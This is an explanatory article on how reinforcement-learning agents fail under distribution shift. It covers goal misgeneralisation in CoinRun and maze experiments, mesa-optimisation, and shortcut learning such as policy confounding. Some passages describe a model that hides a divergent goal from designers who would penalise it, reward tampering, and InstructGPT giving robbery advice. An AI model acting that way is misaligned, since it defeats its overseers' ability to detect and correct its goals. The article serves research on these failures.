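# How reinforcement-learning agents behave under distribution shift and limited computation, and what this shows about their failures

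## How a trained policy can fail outside its training conditions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The program, called an agent, acts in a real or simulated world called its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, which is a number the designers use to express what they want it to achieve. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models.

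Training covers a limited set of situations, and an agent eventually meets others. The difference between the two is called distribution shift, and situations that training missed or covered only very rarely are called out-of-distribution. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang et al., 2021) criticised much research for still testing agents in exactly the environment they had trained in, and reported that the resulting agents often did badly after even slight changes to it. Some agents get stuck or act erratically, while others stay as skilful as before but pursue a goal that nobody asked for.

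### How an agent learns from reward

In this example, an agent moves along a corridor of ten cells, numbered 1 to 10 from left to right. It starts in cell 1, and a coin always lies in cell 10. On each step the agent moves one cell left, moves one cell right or stays put. Entering the coin's cell earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one run of the task. All other steps earn 0, and the episode ends after 20 steps if the agent hasn't reached the coin.

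The agent's policy is the learned rule that maps its observations to actions. Its return is the total reward it collects from a given moment to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards weighted less. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual formula, G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, an agent that walks straight to the coin earns its reward on the ninth step, for a return of 0.99⁸, or about 0.92. A two-step detour lowers that to 0.90. The value of a state is the agent's expected return from there if it follows its policy, so cell 9 can have a high value even though the agent earns nothing for standing in it.

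Many methods, called actor-critic methods, train a policy (the "actor") together with a value estimator (the "critic"). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), from OpenAI, introduced the best-known of these, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps, often in many copies of the environment, and records the results. It then computes an advantage for each action, which measures how much better things went than the critic had estimated. Over a single step the advantage is r + γV(next state) − V(current state), where V is the critic's estimate. Suppose the critic puts cell 8 at 0.80 and cell 9 at 0.90. A move from 8 to 9 then has an advantage of 0 + 0.99 × 0.90 − 0.80, about 0.09. This is positive, so the update makes "right" more probable in cell 8. PPO also uses the new data to move the critic's estimates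 towards the returns that followed.

A limit on the size of each update keeps this process stable. Write ρ for an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and A for its advantage. PPO maximises the average, over the recorded steps, of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where "clip" holds ρ inside the stated range. With ε at 0.2, an action that had a probability of 0.5 and a positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability passes 0.6. In tests on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without any limit. PPO remains a reference point for language models too: *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) starts its technical background from it.

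Each of these updates uses situations that the agent has visited. In the corridor there are only nine, with the agent in one of cells 1 to 9 and the coin in cell 10, so no update depends on what the policy would do with a coin in cell 3. "Go right" and "go to the coin" prescribe the same action in all nine situations and earn the same return, so the reward cannot favour one over the other. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of a network's parameters can both do well in training and still behave differently afterwards. Which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters, and on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to favour some rules over others.

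### What can change after training

Kirk and colleagues classify the possible changes by which part of the environment varies, using driving as an example. A new city changes the starting states, rain or dusk changes the observations, a different road surface changes the dynamics (what happens after an action), and a new destination changes the reward. In the corridor, mirroring the camera picture would change the observations, and a slippery floor that carries the agent two cells at a time would change the dynamics.

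By this classification, moving the coin changes the starting state. It changes where the agent can get reward, but the reward rule is still 1 for reaching the coin. The distinction affects whether a failure can be blamed on the agent. No policy could be expected to keep up if the designers changed the reward rule without telling the agent, but moving the coin leaves the task as the designers always meant it.

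There is less evidence about changes in dynamics than about changes in states or observations. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 varied the states, 29 varied the observations, and only 19 varied the dynamics. They attribute this to the fact that redrawing or rearranging a scene is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

An agent can also cause a distribution shift through its own actions. Shah and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent earns reward for apples, loses reward when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. In the longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, which left it in a world without monsters that it had rarely seen in training.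 It kept gathering shields and ended with fewer apples than an agent trained on the long episodes. In a second grid world, the agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left. This experiment had no separate test phase. As the agent got better at chopping, it cleared the forest, then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to limit its chopping.

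### The corridor with the coin moved

Now the agent starts in cell 5, and the coin is equally likely to be in any of the other nine cells. "Go to the coin" always succeeds. "Go right" succeeds only when the coin is in cells 6 to 10, which happens 5 times in 9, or 56%. Without discounting, the regret of "go right", meaning its shortfall against the best possible policy, is 4/9 of a coin per episode.

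Neither change alone would have exposed the difference. If the agent starts in cell 5 and the coin stays in cell 10, both rules take it right to the coin. If the agent starts in cell 1 and the coin is anywhere in cells 2 to 10, "go right" takes it through every cell, so it picks up the coin on the same step as it would under the other rule. A designer who ran only these two separate tests would have seen perfect scores on both and wrongly concluded that the agent goes to the coin.

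A third rule fits the training data just as well: memorise the nine training situations and stay put in any other. A policy following this rule would walk right when the coin is in cell 10, because it has memorised those situations, but would otherwise stand still until time runs out. It would therefore succeed in one of 9 attempts, or 11%.

### Three limits on computation

In principle, an agent that sees only part of its environment can work out the best action wherever it finds itself. It keeps a probability for every possible hidden state, updates all of them by Bayes' rule after each observation, and picks the best action given the updated probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning* calls this computation "wildly intractable", and practical agents use approximations. An agent is bounded if its memory, its learning or its computation before each action is too limited for optimal behaviour.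 The approximation it ends up with depends on which of these resources is short.

Capacity is how much a network can represent, and researchers usually approximate it by the number of parameters. A table for "go to the coin" needs an entry for each of the 90 combinations of agent cell and coin cell, while a table for "go right" needs only one entry. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, the table for "go to the coin" would need almost 100 million entries. A network can avoid the table by learning to compare the two positions, but the comparison also uses capacity, and a small network that does not learn it loses no reward as long as the coin stays where it was in training.

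Separately, an agent can have too little training, either because it practises for too few steps or because it practises in too few different situations. Kirk and colleagues describe the standard protocol for Procgen, a set of video games in which a program generates each level, such as a maze layout, at random. The agent trains for 25 million steps on a fixed set of 200 levels and is then tested on the full range of levels. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) note in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that when training lacks variety, algorithms tend to memorise simple sequences of actions, which fail when anything changes. More practice in the same situations does not help, since even a billion more episodes in the original corridor would give the agent no information about a coin in cell 3.

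Decision-time computation is the search, recurrent steps or reasoning that an agent performs before it acts. Suppose the go-right agent has an accurate simulator of the corridor and searches three moves ahead, heading for the coin if it finds it and otherwise going right. From cell 5, the search finds coins in cells 2 to 4 and 6 to 8, and going right reaches those in cells 9 and 10. The agent misses only a coin in cell 1, so its success rate rises from 5 in 9 to 8 in 9. Searching four moves ahead raises it to 9 in 9. In the training corridor, though, an agent with no search does equally well, so the designers could not tell from the training return that they had allowed too little computation.

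Langosco and colleagues cite a 2010 observation by Singh and others that agents with limited experience or computation often earn more of the true reward when they train on a substitute for it. A substitute is easier to learn from if it gives reward more often or depends on something simpler to detect. The advantage lasts only while the substitute remains correlated with the true reward.

### Telling the failures apart

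The intended goal is what the designers want the agent to achieve, and a correct training reward expresses it. A proxy goal, such as "reach the right-hand end" in the corridor, calls for nearly the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues distinguish capability failure, in which an agent acts incompetently in a new situation, from goal misgeneralisation, in which it stays competent but acts as if pursuing a proxy goal. In their best-known example, from the Procgen game CoinRun, the agent ran to the end of the level and usually ignored a coin that the researchers had moved.

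Goal misgeneralisation and capability failures both differ from reward misspecification, in which the training reward fails to express what the designers want. Langosco and colleagues test for misspecification by checking how the agent scores on the training reward in the new situation. If the reward is misspecified, the agent misbehaves but scores well. In goal misgeneralisation, it scores badly because it is pursuing a different goal. It also scores badly in a capability failure, so distinguishing these two requires examining its behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of goal-directedness for this purpose.

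The corridor example shows why the score is needed. Suppose the designers wanted the agent to collect coins but rewarded it for reaching cell 10, where the episode ended. The go-right agent would behave as before and collect the same number of coins, but the fault would lie in the designers' reward.

| What the agent learned | What the training reward paid for | Training reward earned in the new corridor | Coins collected | Diagnosis |
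|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | The coin | 9 in 9 | 9 in 9 | No failure |
| Go right | The coin | 5 in 9 | 5 in 9 | Goal misgeneralisation |
| Nine memorised situations | The coin | 1 in 9 | 1 in 9 | Capability failure |
| Go right | Reaching cell 10 | 9 in 9 | 5 in 9 | Reward misspecification |

Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new situation before they call a failure goal misgeneralisation. They count the agent as capable if a little tuning would get it to do the task. By that standard, the second row holds only if brief extra training would get the agent to turn left for a coin. Their definition requires only that the behaviour fit a goal, so a goal need not exist anywhere inside the network.

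They also show both failures in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world, in an order it could not know in advance. During training, a partner always visited them in the correct order, so the agent learned to follow. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead swapped the partner for one that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and kept losing reward, even though its observations included the losses. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. Competence therefore made the result worse here, unlike in the corridor, where the go-right agent still beats the one that freezes.

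The difference affects what designers should do. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans with one learned model of how the world responds and another of what earns reward. A better model of the world should reduce capability failures, but it can also make the agent more effective at reaching the wrong goal if the reward model is wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that designers can write a flawed reward and then also get an agent whose goal generalises badly. In that case, a low score on the training reward would reveal the bad generalisation but not the flaw in the reward.

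Researchers have four main explanations for why trained policies fail in these ways. One is that the agent has learned a goal and keeps pursuing it when the environment changes. Another, which doesn't require the agent to have a goal, is that it has learned shortcuts, which are features or rules that predict success in training but don't cause it. The agent may also be too small to learn its whole environment, and so have settled on a rule that works well enough in the part it usually sees. Or it may pursue the right reward with a misspecified model, meaning that none of the beliefs it can hold correctly describes its environment.

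## The view that agents learn goals that outlast the change of environment

According to the goal-based explanation, if an agent crosses unfamiliar levels safely and keeps ending up in the same kind of place, then training has given it a goal that survived the change of environment along with the skill. Choosing the reward doesn't let designers choose the goal, because training keeps any parameters that earn enough reward in the training situations.

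Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) made the argument with invented examples in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, before anyone had demonstrated the effect in a trained agent. Two 2022 papers, one by Langosco and colleagues and one by Shah and colleagues, gave the first demonstrations. Later work still relies on them. For example, *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, cites both as its evidence that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward.

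### A correct reward leaves the goal open

Hubinger and colleagues give an example much like the corridor, in which an agent learns to navigate mazes where every door is red. In these mazes, the agent would receive the same reward whether it was rewarded for reaching a door or for reaching anything red. If it later encounters blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may head for the doors, or it may head just as reliably for the red objects.

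A few blue doors in training would resolve that case, but another of their examples is harder to fix. An agent can press a button that turns on a lamp ten seconds later. Nothing else turns on the lamp, and the reward depends only on the lamp. An agent whose goal is to press the button and an agent whose goal is to light the lamp will both press as often as they can. The training data show that the reward comes from the lamp, because it arrives ten seconds after the press. But training scores the agent's actions, and both agents take the same ones. Designers can therefore supply enough information to identify the right goal and still have no guarantee that the agent learns it.

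The general argument takes two lines. It concerns a policy that chooses its actions by searching for whatever best serves an objective of its own:

θ\* = arg max over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Here θ is the network's parameters and π_θ is the policy they produce. O_base is the base objective, which the designers train on and which in reinforcement learning is normally the expected return. O_mesa is the mesa-objective, which the policy itself pursues (Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa" as the opposite of "meta"). The base objective score depends on the mesa-objective only through the policy, so two mesa-objectives that produce the same policy in training get the same score, as "go right" and "go to the coin" did in the corridor.

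Even a highly capable model could represent its designers' wishes accurately and still have a different goal. Ngo and colleagues argue that the optimisation algorithm, rather than the model, selects the model's goals. It adjusts the model's parameters towards low training error, with a bias towards certain solutions, such as simple ones.

Their rule of thumb is that, all else equal, the more consistently a goal correlates with reward, the more likely a policy is to learn it. More varied tasks would break many accidental correlations, like the one between doors and the colour red, but some might remain. For example, many real tasks require an agent to acquire resources, so training on all of them could still reinforce resource acquisition as a goal. A goal can also correlate with reward because it concerns the mechanism that delivers reward. The goal "Maximise the number my supervisor records",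 for instance, fits any reward function. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accordingly says that reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with that mechanism, can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation.

### Four games with a changed target

Langosco and colleagues trained the agents with PPO in four environments they adapted from the Procgen games. Each agent's network picks actions from the current screen image alone, with no memory of earlier ones. Training ran for 200 million steps, normally on 100,000 generated levels, which is too much variety for an agent to rely on memorised routes. The researchers changed the environment only after training, and they saw the same behaviour when they repeated the training with different random seeds.

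In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin that gives a reward of 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues put it in a random reachable place, the agent still avoided the hazards and ran to the end, generally passing the coin by. They interpreted its goal as moving right, and a further test with an end wall that the agent could walk through supported this interpretation over "go to the wall". The coin may have attracted the agent slightly, because the agent missed it less often than they estimated a policy that couldn't see coins would.

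In the first maze experiment, a mouse looked for cheese, which was in the top right corner of every training maze. When the researchers then placed the cheese at random, the mouse still went to the top right corner. This takes more skill than running right, because the program generates a new maze each time and the mouse has to find a new route to the corner.

In both games the agent could rely on a position instead of an object. To remove that option, Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then tested it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so that it had to follow either colour or shape. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to get there. Neither object is the yellow line it was trained to reach, so Langosco and colleagues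 call the result goal misgeneralisation only on the assumption that the designers wanted the agent to collect lines. Even without that assumption, the experiment shows a strong preference for colour that the reward didn't require.

In the keys-and-chests game, the proxy goal of collecting keys is a real part of the task. The agent picks up keys in a maze, each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. With 5 keys and 10 chests, for instance, every key can open a chest, so an agent that hunts for keys and opens the chests it comes across does well. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. With 10 keys and 5 chests, half the keys are useless, but the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest.

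That detour need not reduce the agent's return by much. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.999, delaying the last chest by 100 steps lowers its value by about 10%. The game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. This stranger mistake could make it miss the last chest entirely.

Hubinger and colleagues had anticipated this kind of proxy with the example of a cleaning robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. The robot does well in training because sweeping makes floors clean, but given the chance, it would scatter the dust and sweep it up again. They also describe a robot whose goal is to fill its vacuum cleaner with dust. It cleans the floor when that is the easiest source of dust, but it would vacuum the soil out of a potted plant if that were easier.

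### The examples beyond these games

Shah and colleagues looked for the same failure in a wider range of systems. Three of their examples are reinforcement-learning agents: the one that kept gathering shields after the monsters had gone, the one that chopped down its forest, and the one that followed a partner who led it to the wrong spheres. In the monster world, shields are worth far more than apples throughout a short training episode, but only at the start of a long episode.

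The forest agent never stopped learning, but in *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post accompanying the paper, the researchers argue that this doesn't protect it. Whenever an agent acts, its whole past is in effect the training set and its present situation is the test. The agent could learn from its mistake because the forest grew back. If the researchers had changed the environment slightly so that a cleared forest never returned, the agent could never have recovered.

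In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) describe asking Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind, to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3. The prompt contained ten worked examples, each with two unknown variables whose values Gopher had to request from the user. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, it still asked a question before answering, such as "What's 6?" This behaviour fits a goal of always asking the user at least one question. Gopher did no reinforcement learning in this example, and the examples with flight booking and image classifiers don't involve it either.

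Their example with InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned by reinforcement learning on human ratings, is doubtful for another reason. The training was supposed to make the model helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it would give advice on how to rob a grocery store. The model seems to have competently pursued helpfulness at the expense of the other two aims. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so such answers may have earned high ratings, in which case the reward was at fault. The researchers asked InstructGPT's developers, who guessed that some raters would have scored these answers high and others low. One way to settle the matter is to ask whether raters would have preferred a polite refusal, but *more examples of goal misgeneralization* predicts that such questions will get harder to answer as systems grow more complicated.

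### When agents learn the proxy

Langosco and colleagues propose two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, since otherwise it will fail outright. A proxy must also correlate with the intended goal in training but not after the distribution shift. CoinRun meets both conditions because its obstacle courses vary widely and its coin stays in the same place throughout training. Langosco and colleagues consider the conditions weak, because almost every real-world problem requires varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. An agent trained under both conditions can still learn the intended goal, so the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias.

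The forum thread *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* opens with the conjecture that an agent loses its skill whenever it loses its intended goal. The conjecture, based on a remark by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, would be reassuring if true. One reply rejects it on the grounds that whatever works in deployment must also have worked in training, but need not serve the same goal in both. In CoinRun, for example, jumping over a buzzsaw is the same problem wherever the coin is, so when the coin is moved, the agent's skills still work and only its correct destination changes.

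Langosco and colleagues suggest that training may favour a proxy over the intended goal because the proxy may depend on simpler features, or because the agent may attain it more often. In the keys-and-chests game, for example, an agent has always picked up at least as many keys as it has opened chests.

Hubinger and colleagues offer three more reasons, one of which concerns computation. If training builds a good proxy into the agent, the agent doesn't have to work out which things lead to reward, and can spend its decision-time computation on better plans. They imagine a child whose only goal is to spread its genes. To avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to realise that an injury now slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Aversion to pain would protect it with much less computation. Penalising slow decisions may therefore make things worse. Hubinger and colleagues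 think such a penalty would discourage training from producing policies that search at all, but any that did arise would be more likely to pursue proxies.

They also expect proxies to be simpler to encode than the right goal. Many wrong goals fit the training data, so it would be surprising if the one right goal were the simplest. A proxy is especially likely to be simpler when the right goal concerns something the agent can't easily infer from its observations, as early humans couldn't infer that DNA existed.

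The remaining reason is that gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, improves each part of a network given the current state of the other parts. An agent benefits from learning to reach the right-hand end of a level even if it hasn't learned why this earns reward. Learning how the right-hand end relates to the coin helps only once the agent can get there. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect agents to become good at pursuing proxies first, and to learn the intended goal only later, if at all.

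These arguments are about tendencies, and no one could have used them to predict that the agent in the maze would follow colour rather than shape. Langosco and colleagues leave open which proxies agents are most likely to learn.

### Why competence can make the failure worse

An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but Langosco and colleagues write that an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad states. Improving those skills may not help.

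When Ngo and colleagues warn of this, they have planning agents in mind. PlaNet, one such agent, has a learned model that estimates the current state, another that predicts what follows each action, and a third that predicts reward. Before acting, it generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and its total reward, and refines its plan towards the best. Suppose a similar agent plays the keys-and-chests game with too little time to do everything, and its reward model has wrongly learned to predict reward for collecting keys but not for opening chests. While the agent predicts movement poorly, it wanders and opens some chests by accident. Once it predicts movement perfectly, it takes the shortest route from key to key and opens only the chests in its path, so it may well get less reward than before, even though it expects more.

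Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that behaves acceptably only because it holds a false belief. Its goal is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence, and it believes that the dirt it removes ceases to exist, so it cleans very well. If it learned that the dirt just goes somewhere else, it would have no more reason to clean.

Ngo and colleagues add that a policy may still misbehave even if it learns a good goal alongside the bad one. They consider a policy that has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its notion of honesty differs even slightly from ours, then the more ways of making money it can generate, the more likely it is that one will be honest by its standard but dishonest by ours.

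Incompetence also tends to be easier to notice than pursuit of the wrong goal. In the forum thread on Christiano's remark, a commenter proposed shutting a robot down whenever its sensors detect something unlike its training data. A factory robot that opened an emergency exit and saw the sky would then stop. Another commenter replied that a new machine on the factory floor might look ordinary enough to pass the check and still lead the robot to pursue the wrong goal. The same problem arises in CoinRun, where a level with the coin halfway along contains nothing the agent hasn't seen before.

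The most serious worry is about systems that can reason about their own training. Shah and colleagues compare a model that does what its designers intend with one that has a different goal but knows its designers would penalise it for showing this. The two behave identically in training, so a correct reward could produce either. Ngo and colleagues argue that training would tend to preserve the second model's goal, because that goal leads it to behave well and so earn high reward. This is an extrapolation from the 2022 experiments. The CoinRun agent sees one screen at a time and has no evident means of representing its designers or deceiving them.

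### Whether the examples prove too little

An obvious objection is that the researchers built most of these environments to produce the effect. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* describes this openly. The Gopher example worked immediately, but for the monster world the team knew from the outset what mechanism they wanted and had to adjust the set-up quite a bit to get it. At one stage the agent learned to run away from the monsters instead of collecting shields, so the team made the monsters faster. At another stage it never learned to plan a path and seemed to wander. The forest began as a version of the monster world for agents that never stop learning, but those agents typically failed even to collect shields, and the team got a clear result only after removing the shields.

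Other attempts failed. In one, the team suspected that a language model that had summarised news articles might learn to value stating facts, and so would invent facts when summarising essays that contained none. The model did sometimes make things up, but the team's impression was that "it does weird stuff", with no clear goal.

Researchers came across two of the cases without designing them. One is the InstructGPT example, whose diagnosis is uncertain. The other is the agent that followed its partner, which came out of earlier DeepMind work on how agents learn from one another. The partner-following agent is therefore the only clear example that was not designed.

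Designed examples are enough to support the central claim, that a correct reward doesn't guarantee the intended goal, because a single counterexample disproves a guarantee, even one built on purpose. Some of the tuning also went into making the agents skilful, which every test of this claim requires. But designed examples can't show how often the failure happens, and Shah and colleagues called for research into how likely it is in practice. A reader of the post concluded that misgeneralisation with this much competence isn't the default in most situations. The reply was that this was true of the systems of 2022 but wouldn't be true of the more general and competent systems to come.

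Another reader thought that the examples showed only a lack of capability. This reader argued that the monster agent failed because it couldn't learn after its environment changed, that the forest agent eventually succeeded, and that it is awkward to speak of a language model's goals at all. The point about the forest is somewhat convincing, since an agent that corrects itself after one disaster has hardly kept its goal. It would not be convincing in a world where the trees never grew back. The monster agent's inability to keep learning explains why its error persisted, but not why it gathered shields so efficiently.

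### Whether a goal needs an optimiser inside

The other main objection is that an agent can pursue a goal, in the sense these experiments can establish, with very simple internal workings. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. They call a trained policy of this kind a mesa-optimiser. Whether a policy qualifies depends on how it works internally, which can't be determined from its behaviour alone. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without performing any search.

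They therefore distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is the goal an observer would infer from behaviour alone. Even a brick has a trivial behavioural objective, which is to behave like a brick. Langosco and colleagues claim only that their agents have behavioural objectives, and their formal test of goal-directedness checks only for these. They explicitly say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation. An agent can misgeneralise without containing an optimiser, and an agent that contains one may have the right objective. *The Veto Variable* likewise treats goal misgeneralisation and mesa-optimisation as separate routes to a bad goal.

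This concession weakens the case for the more alarming predictions. We can expect a policy that computes its actions from an objective to find new means to the same end when circumstances change, but we have no reason to expect this of the CoinRun network if it has merely acquired a strong tendency to press "right". Ngo and colleagues' point about better planning also applies only if the policy plans.

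Hubinger and colleagues do give a reason to expect that training will sometimes produce optimisers. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Let training supply P bits in total, and let the environment consist of N different situations that each need their own policy. Producing a policy that can contribute x bits of search whenever it acts costs training f(x) bits. Training spreads what remains over all N situations, while the policy can devote its whole search to the situation it is in. Each situation therefore gets

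(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and training favours the x that makes this largest. Suppose, for illustration, that P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 situations the best x is 5, and training's own tuning contributes 97.5 bits to each situation against 5 from search. With 50 situations the best x is 25, and tuning contributes only 7.5. Search has gone from a minor supplement to most of the work. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it suggests that the variety an agent needs for robust skills may also push it towards searching for itself.

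The Procgen agents of 2022 were not especially likely to be optimisers by the account of Hubinger and colleagues, who expect optimisers more readily in networks that can store intermediate results. The agents couldn't do this from one step to the next. Hubinger and colleagues also expect training to produce mostly collections of well-tuned rules when designers use far more computation to train a policy than to run it.

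Ngo and colleagues use a looser notion, under which a policy plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to certain favoured outcomes. The predictions and outcomes may be implicit in the network's weights and activations. Ngo and colleagues take no firm position on how far existing networks plan in this way, but they claim that networks will do it much more over time, because planning makes efficient use of limited data and developers will build systems that are able to plan.

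## The view that agents learn shortcuts and habits, not goals

An agent could run to the end of every CoinRun level without having the end of the level as its goal. It might have learned a large set of rules for which button to press given what is on the screen, such as "jump when a buzzsaw is near" and "otherwise press right". None of these rules refers to a destination. This explanation assumes only that many rules fit the training data, as the corridor example showed, and that training tends to settle on rules that are easy to use. Such an agent fails when a change breaks the link between the features it relies on and success.

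### An easy rule in Pong

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles move up and down to hit a ball back and forth. The computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the two are usually at similar heights. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Following either one works against this opponent, so the reward doesn't favour following the ball. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect an agent's decision, don't expose the shortcut because they highlight the ball and both paddles, as they might for an agent that was playing properly.

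Delfosse and colleagues exposed the shortcut by making the opponent stand still after returning the ball. PPO agents trained on the normal game won it by 16.0 points on average but lost the changed game by 12.6. Agents trained on the changed game from the start won it by 18.1. PPO could therefore learn to play against a motionless opponent, but training on the normal game hadn't required it to.

Researchers have no agreed measure of how easy a rule is. A rule is plausibly easier if it uses fewer inputs, needs no memory or depends on something simple to detect. The agent that preferred colour to shape in Langosco and colleagues' maze fits this. A more precise version of the argument starts from the fact that a network can learn to ignore any input that doesn't help it predict rewards or choose actions. Which inputs help depends partly on what the agent does.

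### How a policy creates its own shortcuts

In CoinRun, the researchers built the misleading correlation into the levels. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) showed in *Bad Habits* that an agent can create one by itself. In what they call policy confounding, the agent's policy determines which situations it sees, and so produces spurious correlations among them.

The main example is the Frozen T-Maze. At the start of each episode, the agent sees a green or purple signal, then has to travel right to a green or purple goal at the far end. The reward is 1 for reaching the matching goal, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for every step. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only in the starting cell, so it needs memory to use the signal later.

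Early in training, the agent moves almost at random, so it can end up in the upper part of the maze after seeing either colour. It must remember the signal to choose the right goal. It then learns a short route to each goal, going up after green and down after purple. From then on, being in the upper part always means that the signal was green, so the agent can forget the signal after its first move and still reach the right goal every time.

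The incentive to remember the signal shrinks towards zero as the agent gets better at taking the matching route. Suppose both colours are equally likely, and the agent takes the matching route with probability p. Once it is on the upper route, an agent that remembers the signal can always earn 1 at the end. An agent that always heads for the green goal from there earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. Forgetting therefore lowers the average reward by 2(1 − p), which is 1 when p is 0.5, 0.2 when p is 0.9, and 0.02 when p is 0.99.

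Suau and colleagues then tested the agents in a maze with a patch of ice in the middle, which made them slip between the upper and lower routes. An agent that saw green, went up and slipped down is now on the lower route, where it has recently been only after seeing purple. If it relies on its location, it goes to the purple goal and loses a point.

They trained PPO agents with ten random seeds and tested them at intervals with and without ice. At first the average return rose in both mazes. With further training, once the agents had committed to their preferred routes, they continued to do well without ice, but their return with ice fell.

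To check that the lost signal was responsible, the researchers swapped the signal's colour in otherwise identical observations and measured how much the network's action probabilities changed. Before training, the swap made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps it had a strong effect in the top right cell, near the goals. By 30,000 steps this effect was weaker, and by 100,000 it had gone, while the effect in the starting cell had grown. The agent had learned to use the signal near the goals, then stopped using it there. Training can therefore replace a better rule with an easier one once both earn the same reward.

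Suau and colleagues define policy confounding by comparing what the agent observes under its own policy with what would happen if someone intervened. Let Φ(s) be the part of the agent's information about state s that it uses. Its policy π confounds this representation if, for some state and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same mismatch appears in what happens next. The left side is the reward in the states that the policy visits and that look like s to the agent. On the right, "do" means placing the agent in any state that looks like s, whether or not the policy would take it there. In the T-Maze, an agent that uses only its location always finds a reward of 1 at the green goal. If someone placed it there, the reward could be 1 or −1, depending on the signal.

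Policy confounding doesn't require memory. In a second environment, Diversion, the agent can always see its row and column. Its best route stays in the top row, so it learns to ignore the row, and it fails when an obstacle forces it to move down. A policy can also make an irrelevant variable useful. If the agent always starts in the same cell and makes the same moves, it can choose every action from the elapsed time alone. Suau and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents seemed to choose actions using game timers and background clouds.

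### Unfamiliar routes and changed environments

Suau and colleagues distinguish failure on an unfamiliar route from failure in a changed environment. In their example, a robot has learned to fetch coffee and to make copies in the printer room. It normally takes a direct corridor to the coffee machine. One day the corridor is blocked, so it goes through the printer room and comes back with copies instead of coffee. This is the first kind of failure, because the route through the printer room was always available. Examples of the second kind of change are a wet floor, which would alter how the robot moves, and a request for a glass of water, which would alter its task.

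Success on such routes is called out-of-trajectory generalisation, where a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode. The ice and the blocked corridor change the environment, but only to force the agent onto a route it could have taken before. The T-Maze agent could have walked from the upper route to the lower one at any time, and probably did while it was exploring. It therefore failed because later training overwrote what it had learned from that experience, not because it lacked the experience.

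The boundary between a changed environment and an unfamiliar route isn't always this clear. In a third environment, Key2Door, an agent must pick up a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. In training it starts near the key, so it can learn that it always has the key when near the door. The researchers test it by starting it near the door without the key. Kirk and colleagues would count a new starting state as a changed environment. Suau and colleagues count it as an unfamiliar route, because the agent could have walked there without the key.

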